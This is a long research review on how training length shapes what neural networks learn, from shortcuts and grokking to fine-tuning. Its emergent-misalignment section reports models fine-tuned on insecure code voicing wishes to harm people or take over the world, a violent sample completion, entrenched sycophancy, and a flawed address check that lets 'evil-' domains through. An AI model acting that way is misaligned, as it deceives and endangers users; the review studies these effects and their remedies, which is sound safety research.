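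A model that relies on the background is such a solution, because majority and minority photographs push it in opposite directions. If 5% of the photographs are minority examples, about two-thirds of all batches of eight contain none, and 28% contain exactly one, which makes up an eighth of the batch. In batches of 256, the share stays close to 5%, so different batches push the model in much more similar directions. The extra penalty is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

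According to the Papernotes summary, Mirzaie and colleagues proved that full and small batches have opposite effects for a linear classifier. They used the dataset in which Nagarajan and colleagues' shortcut slowly loses influence, but made the shortcut larger. The summary also gives worst-group accuracies for ordinary networks. The image results are the best of six learning rates, while the text models used a fixed rate.

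| Batch size | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79.7% | 46.0% | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| 32 | 73.2% | 45.3% | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| 128 | 70.4% | 44.3% | 75.8% | 53.7% |
| 256 | 68.2% | 45.0% | 75.2% | – |

Smaller batches help a lot on Waterbirds and a little on MultiNLI. On CelebA, the best result was 51.9%, with batches of 16. Smaller batches mean more updates per epoch, so part of the gain could come from longer training unless the runs had the same number of updates.

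In independent work, *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) showed that small batches shrink the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs to zero, which full-batch training does only with an explicit penalty. This effect is also proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. A shortcut predicts the training labels, so it is not an irrelevant input. But a network can use irrelevant inputs to memorise minority examples. Small batches may therefore also weaken shortcuts by making memorisation harder, though this is conjecture.

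### Grokking

The effects described so far occur mostly while the model still has something to learn from its training data. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then starts to get them right. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all equations for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

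The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of solving the held-out equations until step 100,000, and approached perfect accuracy on them only near step one million. From about step 100 to step 100,000, its loss on the held-out equations rose, which would normally be a reason to stop training. In a related task, with about a quarter of the equations available for training, each percentage point of data removed made the network take 40–50% longer to generalise. With larger datasets, the delay often shrank or disappeared.

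Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to competition between two mechanisms inside the network, one that memorises the equations and one that computes the answers. The network learns the memorising mechanism first, but the computing mechanism produces equally confident answers with smaller weights overall. Training with *weight decay*, which penalises large weights, therefore gradually shifts the network from memorising to computing.

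Memorising becomes less efficient with every new equation, whereas one rule covers them all. This implies a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient than using the rule. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already learned the rule would lose it if training continued on a small enough part of the data. They observed this and called it *ungrokking*. Near the critical size, they found networks that improved late but only partially, reaching 83% accuracy in one example.

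Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues didn't use it in their million-step run. The slow drift towards solutions whose norm is small relative to their margins may have had a similar effect, but the theorems about this drift don't cover a transformer that is still changing its features.

Grokking shows that a network can change its solution long after it fits the training data. But the early solution in these experiments is ordinary overfitting rather than a shortcut, as we can see from the network's poor accuracy on held-out equations.

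### From word order to grammar

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found a late change that does involve a shortcut. One of their tasks was to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The shortcut is to move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, which requires working out the sentence's grammatical tree. Both rules give the right answer for every question in the training data.

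The word-order rule and the tree rule produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The word-order rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the tree rule produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The conflict test is made up of sentences like this, so a model scores 0% if it uses the word-order rule and 100% if it uses the tree rule.

Murty and colleagues trained transformers from scratch for 300,000 steps, with ten random starting points for each network depth. Accuracy on familiar sentence types levelled off early. Models with the best depth averaged less than 40% on the conflict test for questions when early stopping would have ended training, but almost 90% by the end of training. On a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, the average rose from below 50% to almost 80%. The word-order rule for this task makes the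 verb agree with the nearest noun, which produces errors such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smile". The late improvement also appeared on a third task, matching nested brackets.

The improvement depended on the number of layers. Murty and colleagues tried networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers. On the two language tasks, the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never learned the tree rule, while most runs at an intermediate depth did. Later studies of these tasks adopted their choice of six layers for questions and four for tenses. A developer who trained only a two-layer network could still conclude at the end of training that transformers don't learn the tree rule.

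### Why some runs switch and others do not

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the switch to sentences outside the question task. In half of the original training data, the model only has to copy a statement. Some of these statements have a clause between the subject and its verb (*center embedding*), as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." A model can predict the words of these statements more easily if it keeps track of which verb belongs to which noun, even though the statements never show how to form the difficult questions.

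None of 50 runs learned the tree rule when Qin and colleagues removed the center-embedded sentences, but the runs strongly favoured it when all the copied sentences were center-embedded. Every model in both groups scored 100% on ordinary test questions. In the tense task, most runs failed when 5% of the sentences were center-embedded, and most succeeded when 50% were.

With mixed data, some runs kept switching between the rules. Qin and colleagues measured this by testing a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change in conflict-test accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. The runs that stabilised ended at either 0% or 100%, and runs that differed only in their random starting point could end at opposite extremes. The unstable runs had steady training loss and ordinary accuracy, but their conflict-test result depended on which checkpoint a developer kept.

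The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect: more variety could make models apply a rule consistently, even if it was the wrong rule. With fewer than five different grammatical trees among the copied sentences, models memorised the structures they had seen and couldn't extend the tree rule to others. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 trees, and with 50 or more, models reliably settled on the tree rule. But when 99% of the copied sentences had no center embedding, a greater variety of structures in the remaining 1% made models settle on the shortcut, the word-order rule.

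### The role of the training objective

Murty and colleagues blamed early stopping for earlier reports that transformers fail on these tests. But the earlier studies also used a different training objective. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five objectives on five grammar tasks. Only ordinary language modelling, which trains the model to predict every word of both the statement and the question, consistently led to the tree rule. Models trained this way averaged about 75% on the English questions after 24 epochs, with some runs reaching 100%. Training the model only to produce the question from the statement usually did not lead to the tree rule, even over the same number of steps. So longer training alone would probably not have reversed many of the earlier results.

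Generative classifiers may have an advantage over ordinary ones because they also have to model the whole input. But objectives that scored only the question sometimes worked. One produced the tree rule in three of five runs with a 12-layer network.

Ahuja and colleagues also looked for both rules inside the models. At step 15,000, one network got 30% of the conflict test right. They switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, and the remaining subnetwork scored 100%. Switching off a different set of heads left a subnetwork that scored 0% on the same test but still answered ordinary questions perfectly. They changed no other parameters, and the same procedure failed on untrained networks, so it probably did not create the rules.

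The word-order subnetwork appeared at about step 6,000 and the tree subnetwork at about step 9,000, when the full model still got only 5% of the conflict test right. Both could still be found for most of the rest of training. Further training made the model rely less on the shortcut without removing the mechanism behind it. Ahuja and colleagues also tried adding 10,000 questions that only the tree rule answers correctly to the original 100,000 examples. With this data, the model learned the tree rule within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a word-order subnetwork.

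### What decides the direction

A shortcut is more likely to weaken if the data contain counterexamples, if these are expensive to memorise, and if the general rule needs a smaller norm than the shortcut combined with memorised exceptions. A small invented example makes this exact for a linear classifier. The animal's shape has size 1 and the background size 3. Each minority photograph also has a detail of size 5 that no other photograph shares, which the classifier can use to memorise it. With *n* minority photographs, the background's share of the max-margin classifier's score on a majority photograph is

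1 / (1 + 1/9 + 4*n*/25)

and the shape provides the rest. The classifier gets a new conflict photograph wrong if the background's share is above one half. This happens with up to five minority photographs, but not with six or more. If the details are twice as large, memorising each photograph costs a quarter as much in squared norm, and the classifier needs 23 minority photographs to get the conflict photograph right. The number of majority photographs makes no difference. Long training moves the classifier towards this solution, so its reliance on the background can rise or fall depending on where it was before.

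The experiments with removed and added examples firmly establish that counterexamples matter for neural networks. The counterexamples don't have to come from the task itself, since copied sentences were enough to teach the rule for questions. A network can also memorise an example and still learn something general from it, as the standard model on Waterbirds did.

The role of parameter norm is less certain. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before they observed it, which is good evidence for their account in simple arithmetic tasks. In grammar tasks, Murty and colleagues found that parameter norms grew at every depth and did not predict which depths succeeded. This result neither supports nor rules out Varma and colleagues' explanation, which compares how much norm two rules need within the same network.

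Ahuja and colleagues propose that transformers end up learning the tree rule because it describes whole sentences more simply, even though the word-order rule is simpler for choosing one verb. They wrote grammars for both rules and scored each grammar by its simplicity and its fit to the data. Transformers tended to learn the tree rule when the tree grammar scored higher, and failed to learn it in a case where the word-order grammar scored higher. This is a correlation across a few artificial datasets, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

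## What changes when a language model is fine-tuned after it has learned its task?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The model learned to write insecure code. Its answers to questions unrelated to code also became disturbing, and included wishes to harm people or take over the world. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task.

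One such training example, from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), involves a script that is meant to fetch alerts only from approved web addresses. The assistant's code checks each address against a pattern in which the dot before the company's name matches any character, so an outsider could pass the check by registering the company's name with "evil-" in front of it.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user asked for it as material for a security course, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect.

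### Task first, misalignment later

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether the misalignment appears along with the coding skill or after it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of each model on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. They trained nearly all the open models twice, with different random seeds.

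The original study's researchers picked eight questions for their interesting answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of those but only 6% of 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (fully aligned). The *misalignment gap* is the secure-code copy's average score minus the insecure-code copy's.

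GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had a statistically significant gap with both seeds. Three others had a significant gap with only one seed. The gap correlated with model size (*r* = 0.67), although a few very large models account for most of the correlation.

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested checkpoints taken every few steps during the single training epoch. They looked for the latest checkpoint without a significant gap and measured how much of the final coding skill the model had by then.

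| Run | Final gap | Latest step without a significant gap (of 40) | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

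On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill by that checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have kept at least 90% of the skill and avoided a significant gap by stopping early.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is the clearest case. In its first run, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. In four other runs, the gap became significant only after step 24 and ended between 1.0 and 2.3 points. Those four results could fit either a late onset or a gap that grew slowly from the first step and took most of the run to become detectable.

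*BLOCK-EM* (2026) provides separate evidence that the amount of training matters. Its method restrains certain internal features of a model during fine-tuning, which prevented most emergent misalignment for one epoch. With more epochs of training, the misalignment returned despite the restraint.

OpenAI doesn't give customers intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The gap shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept 97.7% of the skill. They tried only this one rate. An appendix gives the original gap as 13.4 points out of 100 on what appears to be the same test, and the reduction from that starting point would be about 58%.

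### Where stopping early fails

By contrast, all 12 open models became misaligned when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned them on reckless medical advice. One model had no checkpoint without a significant gap. For the others, the last such checkpoint came within the first four steps, at an average of 38.6% of training progress. No model reached 90% of its training progress without a significant gap.

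The 38.6% is not directly comparable with the 93% for code, because progress means the share of the total fall in training loss in the medical runs and the share of the final skill in the code runs. A model can acquire most of a skill before its loss stops falling. But misalignment also appears much earlier with medical data when measured in training steps, which don't depend on how progress is defined. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless medical advice is close to what the test measures, since many of the test's sentences are about safety and harm. For these models, learning the task and becoming misaligned may be largely the same thing.

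They also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. After training on insecure code, the models from 13 runs gave significantly less truthful answers than their secure-code controls. In 11 of these runs, early stopping avoided the problem and kept 99% of the skill on average. In the other two, the models became less truthful while learning the task or before learning it. At the last safe checkpoint, the DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run had learned only 5.9% of the skill, and the Llama-3.1-70B run had learned none. In the DeepSeek run, truthfulness and code security fell closely together (*r* = 0.89).

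*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell in most of its experiments. The researchers then tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data, but none produced a model that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

This doesn't directly contradict the results for insecure code. If a model has nearly all of a skill by step 8 but its loss keeps falling until step 40, stopping at step 8 suits a developer who cares about the skill but not one who needs the lowest loss. The 29 schedules also cover only one combination of model and data, which may behave more like the medical advice than the code.

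### What the tests can detect

A gap can exist without being statistically significant, because significance depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap. Schreiber and Goldstein count Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 as misalignment (*p* < 0.001), but not a larger gap of 1.34 in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (*p* = 0.205). The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two copies were equally aligned.

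Scores between 0 and 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so a difference of 1.34 can give a *p*-value of 0.205 only if at least one of the two copies had fewer than about 50 scored answers, out of a planned 720. The researchers left out answers that consisted of code, which probably explains the shortfall. If checkpoints lost answers in the same way, some "safe" ones may have had sizeable gaps that the test was too weak to detect.

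The search for a safe checkpoint is also lenient, because it starts at the end of training and moves backwards only until the gap is not significant. If the measured gap fluctuates around the threshold, the search picks the latest checkpoint where the gap falls below it by chance, even if earlier checkpoints had a significant gap. A developer would need fresh test sentences to confirm the choice.

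The scoring adds some uncertainty. When a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 100 of the answers, the two judges differed by 2.27 points on average. Their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly below the conventional minimum of 0.667. Random disagreement mostly averages out over hundreds of answers, so it can't easily explain a gap of 3 or 4 points, but a systematic difference between judges could matter for gaps of about 1 point. In the sample of 100, both judges gave the insecure-code answers higher scores than the secure-code answers. That sample mixed models with and without emergent misalignment and deliberately balanced high and low scores, so it can't confirm or refute the main result. Nobody rescored the individual models with a second judge.

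Early stopping may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their models system prompts such as an instruction to be evil. Under three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, much closer to the fully trained model (52–53%) than to the secure-code control (21–27%). Qwen3-235B therefore probably already had the tendency toward misalignment at the "safe" checkpoint. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, however, gave 45% misaligned answers, fairly close to its control (36%) and far below the fully trained model (74%).

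*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a broader doubt about how stable these effects are. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### A broad rule that fits the data

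A model can fit the insecure-code data equally well by learning to write insecure code when someone asks for code or by learning to act like someone who means harm. The data contains no examples in which acting harmfully gives the wrong answer, so training doesn't correct it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why a model would adopt the broad rule and, according to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), showed that it is the easier solution. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), they argue that models fine-tuned on different harmful data converge on a shared internal direction for general misalignment, and that this broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one restricted to the task. This makes some intuitive sense, because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to represent both the bad advice and the condition that limits it to medicine.

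Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe the broad rule as a *persona*. The language model that wrote the insecure examples had instructions to hide the flaws, as a malicious programmer would, so the same persona lies behind every example. They write the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

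P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, persona) × P(persona | *x*)

where the sum runs over all the personas the model can adopt. Suppose a malicious persona gives a harmful answer to some question half the time, and the others never do. If fine-tuning raises the malicious persona's probability from 0.1% to 10%, harmful answers rise from 0.05% to 5%. Because the training examples favour this persona regardless of what the user asks, its probability can rise for questions about history or marriage as well. With the security-course requests, fine-tuning favours a teacher instead, and a teacher's answers to other questions are harmless.

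Experiments on models' internal activations partly support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a small set of internal directions that existed before fine-tuning and were shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing these directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The first gradient step already pushed the model towards broad misalignment, so the late onset in DeepSeek-V3.1 may be when a growing tendency becomes visible in its answers.

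Other explanations are still possible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations rest on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. It also cites evidence that misaligned models misbehave in different ways: those trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice give directly harmful recommendations.

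Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call all this shortcut learning, and in a broad sense it is, because the persona accompanies the task in the training data and leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere. But the persona is a property of the answers, so the input contains no cue that a tester could swap, as they could swap the background of a cow photograph. The 240 sentences measure how far a behaviour has spread, not how much the model relies on a surface pattern.

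The closest parallel is the grammar experiment in which transformers switched from the word-order rule to the tree rule after long training. The tree rule was the more general one, and the researchers wanted the models to learn it, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model on insecure code wants it to learn the narrow rule. Betley and colleagues compared emergent misalignment to grokking. If the comparison holds, the late onset of misalignment is evidence that continued training can broaden what a model has learned, which is nearly the opposite of making it rely more on surface patterns.

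### Longer training on worked reasoning

Long fine-tuning can also help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct worked solutions. They tested it on mathematics and other tasks throughout training. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Point in training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
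|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Step 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| Step 80 (1 epoch) | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| Step 640 (8 epochs) | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

After eight epochs, the model was better than at the start on all four tests, but a developer who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that the training improved mathematics and damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Its answers to the mathematics problems averaged 22,700 tokens at step 20 and 5,300 at the end. Ren and colleagues think the model first imitates the length of the worked solutions and only later learns to use techniques such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end. If so, further training made it less dependent on a surface pattern. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse,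 and its answers stayed long.

Repetition also helped. With 640 steps and the same batch size, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on a harder mathematics test, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000. Repeating examples is therefore not harmful in itself, though it may have caused the collapses in the class-balanced image classifiers.

To find out when training becomes excessive, Ren and colleagues doubled its length to 16 epochs. When the learning rate started at 0.00005 and decayed towards zero, performance stayed stable or kept improving. When the rate stayed at 0.00005 throughout, some of the other tasks declined late in training. At a constant 0.0001, performance dropped broadly, even in mathematics, and the answers grew longer again. The number of epochs was the same in all three runs, so it can't explain the damage by itself. (The link between learning rate and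 forgetting comes up again with models that have had very long pretraining.)

The drop under the harshest schedule looks like a general loss of ability, because it affected the training task along with the others. None of these tests sets a shortcut against a core feature. After training on the long solutions, the models' ability improved, but they also complied with harmful requests more often, and 67.3% of the responses to such requests contained justifications such as "for educational purposes". The figure was 31.0% after training on the same problems without the long reasoning and 6.3% before any fine-tuning.

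### A restaurant-review shortcut

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested a more familiar kind of shortcut. They fine-tuned language models to rate restaurant reviews, using only positive reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambience and negative reviews that didn't, so a mention of ambience perfectly predicted a positive review. For a conflict test, they counted how often the models still followed this pattern on 4,279 reviews that broke it.

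They then trained the models further with *consistency training*, which rewards a model for giving consistent answers, for example across several attempts at a question or several phrasings of it. In most of the seven methods they tried, the model answers new prompts, the method selects or revises some of the answers, and the model trains on the result. No human corrects the labels, so one might expect this training to make a model that already relies on ambience rely on it more.

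Fine-tuning had no consistent effect on reliance on the shortcut, which fell in 50% of 173 runs. For the five methods that train on the model's own answers, the average change was less than 4 percentage points. Of the two methods that compare a prompt with a reworded version, one raised reliance by an average of 9.5 points and the other lowered it by 13.2, but neither result was clearly distinguishable from chance over 20 runs.

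Further training did entrench *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Africa and Mani induced it with about 20 arithmetic exercises in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. Consistency training then reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs, compared with 72% of 160 runs for emergent misalignment. The researchers suggest that the method strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts and attempts, and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers were consistent in this way, following a rigid template of validation and praise.

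The confirmation habit resembles a shortcut, since agreeing with the user gave the right answer in every training example and the wrong one in the test. So whether further training strengthens a learned pattern seems to depend on the pattern, as it did for word overlap and negation words in BERT. It also depended on how the training answers were selected, since sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7 points) when models trained on their own single most likely answers. In the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base versions but had almost no net effect in versions that had already been instruction-tuned. This experiment provides little evidence about extra epochs on the original reviews, because the second stage used labels from the models themselves.

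### Removing part of the update

Two other remedies leave the length of training alone and change the update that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. Both start from the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning, ΔW, and use singular value decomposition to write it as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern **v** in a layer's input and adds one pattern **u** to the layer's output. The numbers σ, listed from largest to smallest, give the strength of each term.

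Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that an unwanted persona sits in the first term. The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, they argue, while the pushes from the task spread over many kinds of flaw, such as weak encryption and hard-coded passwords. They prove that, apart from sampling noise, the first term matches the persona's direction with an accuracy of at least

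1 − 2*T* / (*S*√*r*)

where 1 is a perfect match, *S* is the strength of the persona's average push, *T* that of the task's, and *r* the number of directions over which the task is spread. If *S* is ten times *T* and *r* is 25, the match is at least 0.96. If the two pushes are equally strong, the guarantee falls to 0.6.

Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the usual way to find **u**₁ and **v**₁ for each layer. It then discards that model and starts again, this time subtracting from each gradient *G* the part that lies along the first term:

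*G* ← *G* − (**u**₁ᵀ*G***v**₁) **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ

The model keeps whatever it already had in that direction, but fine-tuning can't add to it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested this method on a coding model with 32 billion parameters and compared it with a version that finds the direction from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. The misalignment figures come from 800 answers to general questions.

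| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Success at insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction, a second epoch brought back much of the misalignment, as in *BLOCK-EM*. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero through three epochs while the coding skill improved, although zero out of 800 could still mean a true rate of up to about 0.4%. On a small model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%.

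GRASP also partly prevented a political slant. Ordinary fine-tuning on financial advice from Reddit, selected to lean right, raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%. With GRASP, it rose only to 39.7%. The quality of the financial advice fell with both methods, from 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

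Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They keep the strongest terms of ΔW and delete the weakest, without retraining. They tested this on three language models and four classification tasks, including toxic comments and MNLI. The gap between accuracy on majority examples and accuracy on minority examples shrank by 23–68% across all 12 combinations, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Keeping 5–20% of the terms gave the best results. Deleting the strongest terms or a random selection worked less well.

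Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its original weights. The method needs no group labels, but they used the gap to choose how many terms to keep, and measuring the gap requires those labels.

Their control experiment may help explain why the two methods target opposite parts of the fine-tuning update. They added a marker to every negative film review in the training data but to no positive ones. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and scored 51% on a balanced test, compared with 88% before fine-tuning. Deleting weak terms now reduced the gap only as fast as it returned the model to its original state, so the shortcut was no longer confined to those terms. A pattern that holds for every example, like this marker or a malicious persona, may dominate the update, while one that often but not always accompanies the answer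 may have a weaker effect on it. The type of fine-tuning also differs. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues train small add-on matrices and leave the original weights fixed (*low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA), and Sun and Troitskii found that models trained this way did not combine full accuracy with a smaller gap.

The persona-subspace experiments also provide direct evidence against changing the gradient. Removing the shared directions from the activations prevented misalignment, but removing them from the weight gradient left it almost unchanged, at 26.6%. Those directions came from the model before fine-tuning, whereas GRASP takes its direction from a completed update, so the two methods may not remove the same thing. A developer can't assume that either end of the decomposition contains the unwanted pattern until someone compares the methods on the same model and data.

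## Does longer pretraining make a model more fragile when it is fine-tuned?

The result of fine-tuning may depend on how long the model was pretrained as well as how long it is fine-tuned. Developers usually assume that a better pretrained model will also be better after fine-tuning. They pretrain most small models far past 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run.

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, while generating one token takes about 2*N*. Training Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same number of operations could train a model with about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model should have a lower loss, but it would take nearly ten times as many operations to generate each token.

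### A better base model that fine-tunes worse

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, its performance after fine-tuning matched that of models pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

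They named this catastrophic overtraining. It set in at about 2.5 trillion tokens and depended on the task. When they fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, the models kept getting better at this task with longer pretraining. But models pretrained for longer also lost more of their other abilities, and they scored lower on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, than models with less pretraining.

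A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the smaller model had trained on about 2,500 per parameter when its decline began. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, the larger model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. It is therefore unclear whether larger models are immune or just hadn't trained for long enough.

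Learning rate is also a confound, because the public checkpoints all come from one run in which it fell as training went on. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was trained on more text than the earlier one, but its learning rate had also fallen further.

### Noise and the U-shaped curve

To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of their own, with 15 to 90 million parameters and 4 to 128 billion tokens. In every run the learning rate fell to zero by the end, whatever the run's length. They then damaged each finished model in a controlled way, by adding random noise to its parameters:

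θ̃ = θ + ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise of the same size for every model. They measured the damage using *perplexity* on ordinary web text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, an effect called *progressive sensitivity*. A model's perplexity after the noise is its perplexity before the noise plus the increase the noise causes. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than this increase grows, so perplexity after the noise falls. Later, the model improves more slowly while the increase keeps growing, so perplexity after the noise rises again. This produces a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point comes earlier when the noise is stronger.

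Springer and colleagues also derived the curve for a simple network with two layers and no nonlinearity. Such a network learns the components of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a component of strength σ removes an error of σ², but it also gives the network new weights for the noise to disturb. With *d* inputs and noise of size γ, this adds 2*d*γ²σ, so the error after noise changes by

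(2*d*γ² − σ)σ

The change is negative, which means an improvement, only when σ is larger than 2*d*γ². The table shows the change for five invented components with 2*d*γ² = 0.5.

| Strength of the component | Error removed by learning it | Damage added by noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | +0.06 |

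Every component improves the undisturbed network, but the last two make the disturbed one worse.

Fine-tuning, which changes the parameters less randomly than noise does, produced the same pattern. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning on mathematics, code or question answering raised perplexity on web text more in models with longer pretraining. A developer could compensate by using a lower learning rate for these models, but they might then learn the new task less well. When Springer and colleagues picked the best learning rate for each new task, perplexity on web text still eventually got worse with longer pretraining on four of six tasks. Performance on the new task itself got worse on two.

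The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more text from the effect of a longer learning rate decay. The learning rate decays over the whole run, so longer runs also train for more steps at low learning rates. The final learning rate was zero in every run, so it can't explain these results.

### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

The decay could matter because of *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move slightly. Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix. With a single parameter *x* and a loss of ½*hx*², the sharpness is *h*, and one training step gives

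*x* ← (1 − η*h*)*x*

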